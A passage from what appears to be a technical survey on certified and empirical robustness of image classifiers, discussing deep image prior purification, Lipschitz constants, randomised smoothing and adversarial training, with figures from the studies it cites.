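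The gain is much larger in some directions. The exact condition is ‖Pδ‖ < R, and P shrinks a perturbation made only of slow patterns to 4.9% of its length. The classifier's radius of 0.141 then covers slow perturbations of length up to 2.9, more than the 1.74 that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. But at a length of 1.74, the guarantee fails once more than about 0.4% of the perturbation's energy lies in the fast patterns. If the energy were spread evenly over all 3,072 patterns of a CIFAR-10 image, the guarantee would hold only if at most 13 of them were fast, and 13 patterns are too few to form a recognisable picture.

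There seems to be no published bound on K for a real deep image prior, and a useful one would probably be hard to get. An error that grows by 1% per round grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 rounds, so multiplying worst cases round by round would give a bound too large to be useful. K may not even be finite, because a ReLU network's gradient has jumps that can send the weights along different paths for two nearly identical images. Stopping rules add more jumps, because a tiny change in the image can move the stopping point by a round or, in Ding's method, change which outputs the method blends. Proving that K is finite would require at least smooth activations and a fixed number of rounds.

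Random starting weights complicate the guarantee further. In the linear model, they shift the output by (I − P)f₀ without changing K, provided the defender uses the same starting weights for both images. With different starting weights, two runs on the same image give different outputs. Liu and Wei measured the corresponding effect in a diffusion purifier. A cloud of perturbed images with radius 1.004 shrank to 0.241 when the random numbers were fixed, but spread to 3.282 when they varied.

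The first of those figures is an average over random perturbations. A certificate needs the worst case, so the figure can't be used as K = 0.24, which would quadruple a certified radius. Liu and Wei also found that the purifier mainly compresses changes that lead away from natural images and largely preserves those that lead from one natural image to another, which an attacker would use. Measuring the same average for deep image prior would require fitting the network twice from the same initialisation, once to an image and once to a slightly changed copy. Even a search for the most damaging change would give only a lower bound on K.

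Randomised smoothing does not need K, because it treats the purifier and classifier as one unit and uses only their predictions on noisy copies of the image. It already works with trained denoisers in front of a classifier, and the untrained network in deep image prior is also a denoiser. A thousand runs of DIPDefend would take 8.6 hours per image, so only the forensic examiner could use this method. Kassis and colleagues note that the certificates smoothing provides for diffusion purifiers cover only small ℓ2 perturbations, and nothing suggests that deep image prior would do better.

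### Adding adversarial training

Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier looks less promising when the attack includes the purifier. Lin and colleagues added TNP, their data-free tensor purifier, to a robust classifier and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 67.73% to 72.85%, with almost no loss on clean images, but the attack probably ignored the purifier. In Croce and colleagues' re-evaluation, none of the five defences built on a robust classifier improved on its underlying classifier, and Lee and Kim later found that one of them, SODEF, lowered its classifier's accuracy from 53.69% to 49.28%.

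Deep image prior has another disadvantage in this role. Perturbations against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers are mostly low-frequency, so it would remove little of them and still blur the image. Training the classifier on purified images could reduce the harm from blurring, but ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and running DIPDefend once on each would take well over a year on a single processor.

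Lipschitz penalties combine with adversarial training more easily, since both act on the same weights and any attack on the classifier tests them together, but the gains have been small. Araujo and colleagues' layer penalty raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 by three points but lowered clean accuracy by more than that. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' extra epoch of gradient penalty on ImageNet raised accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point.
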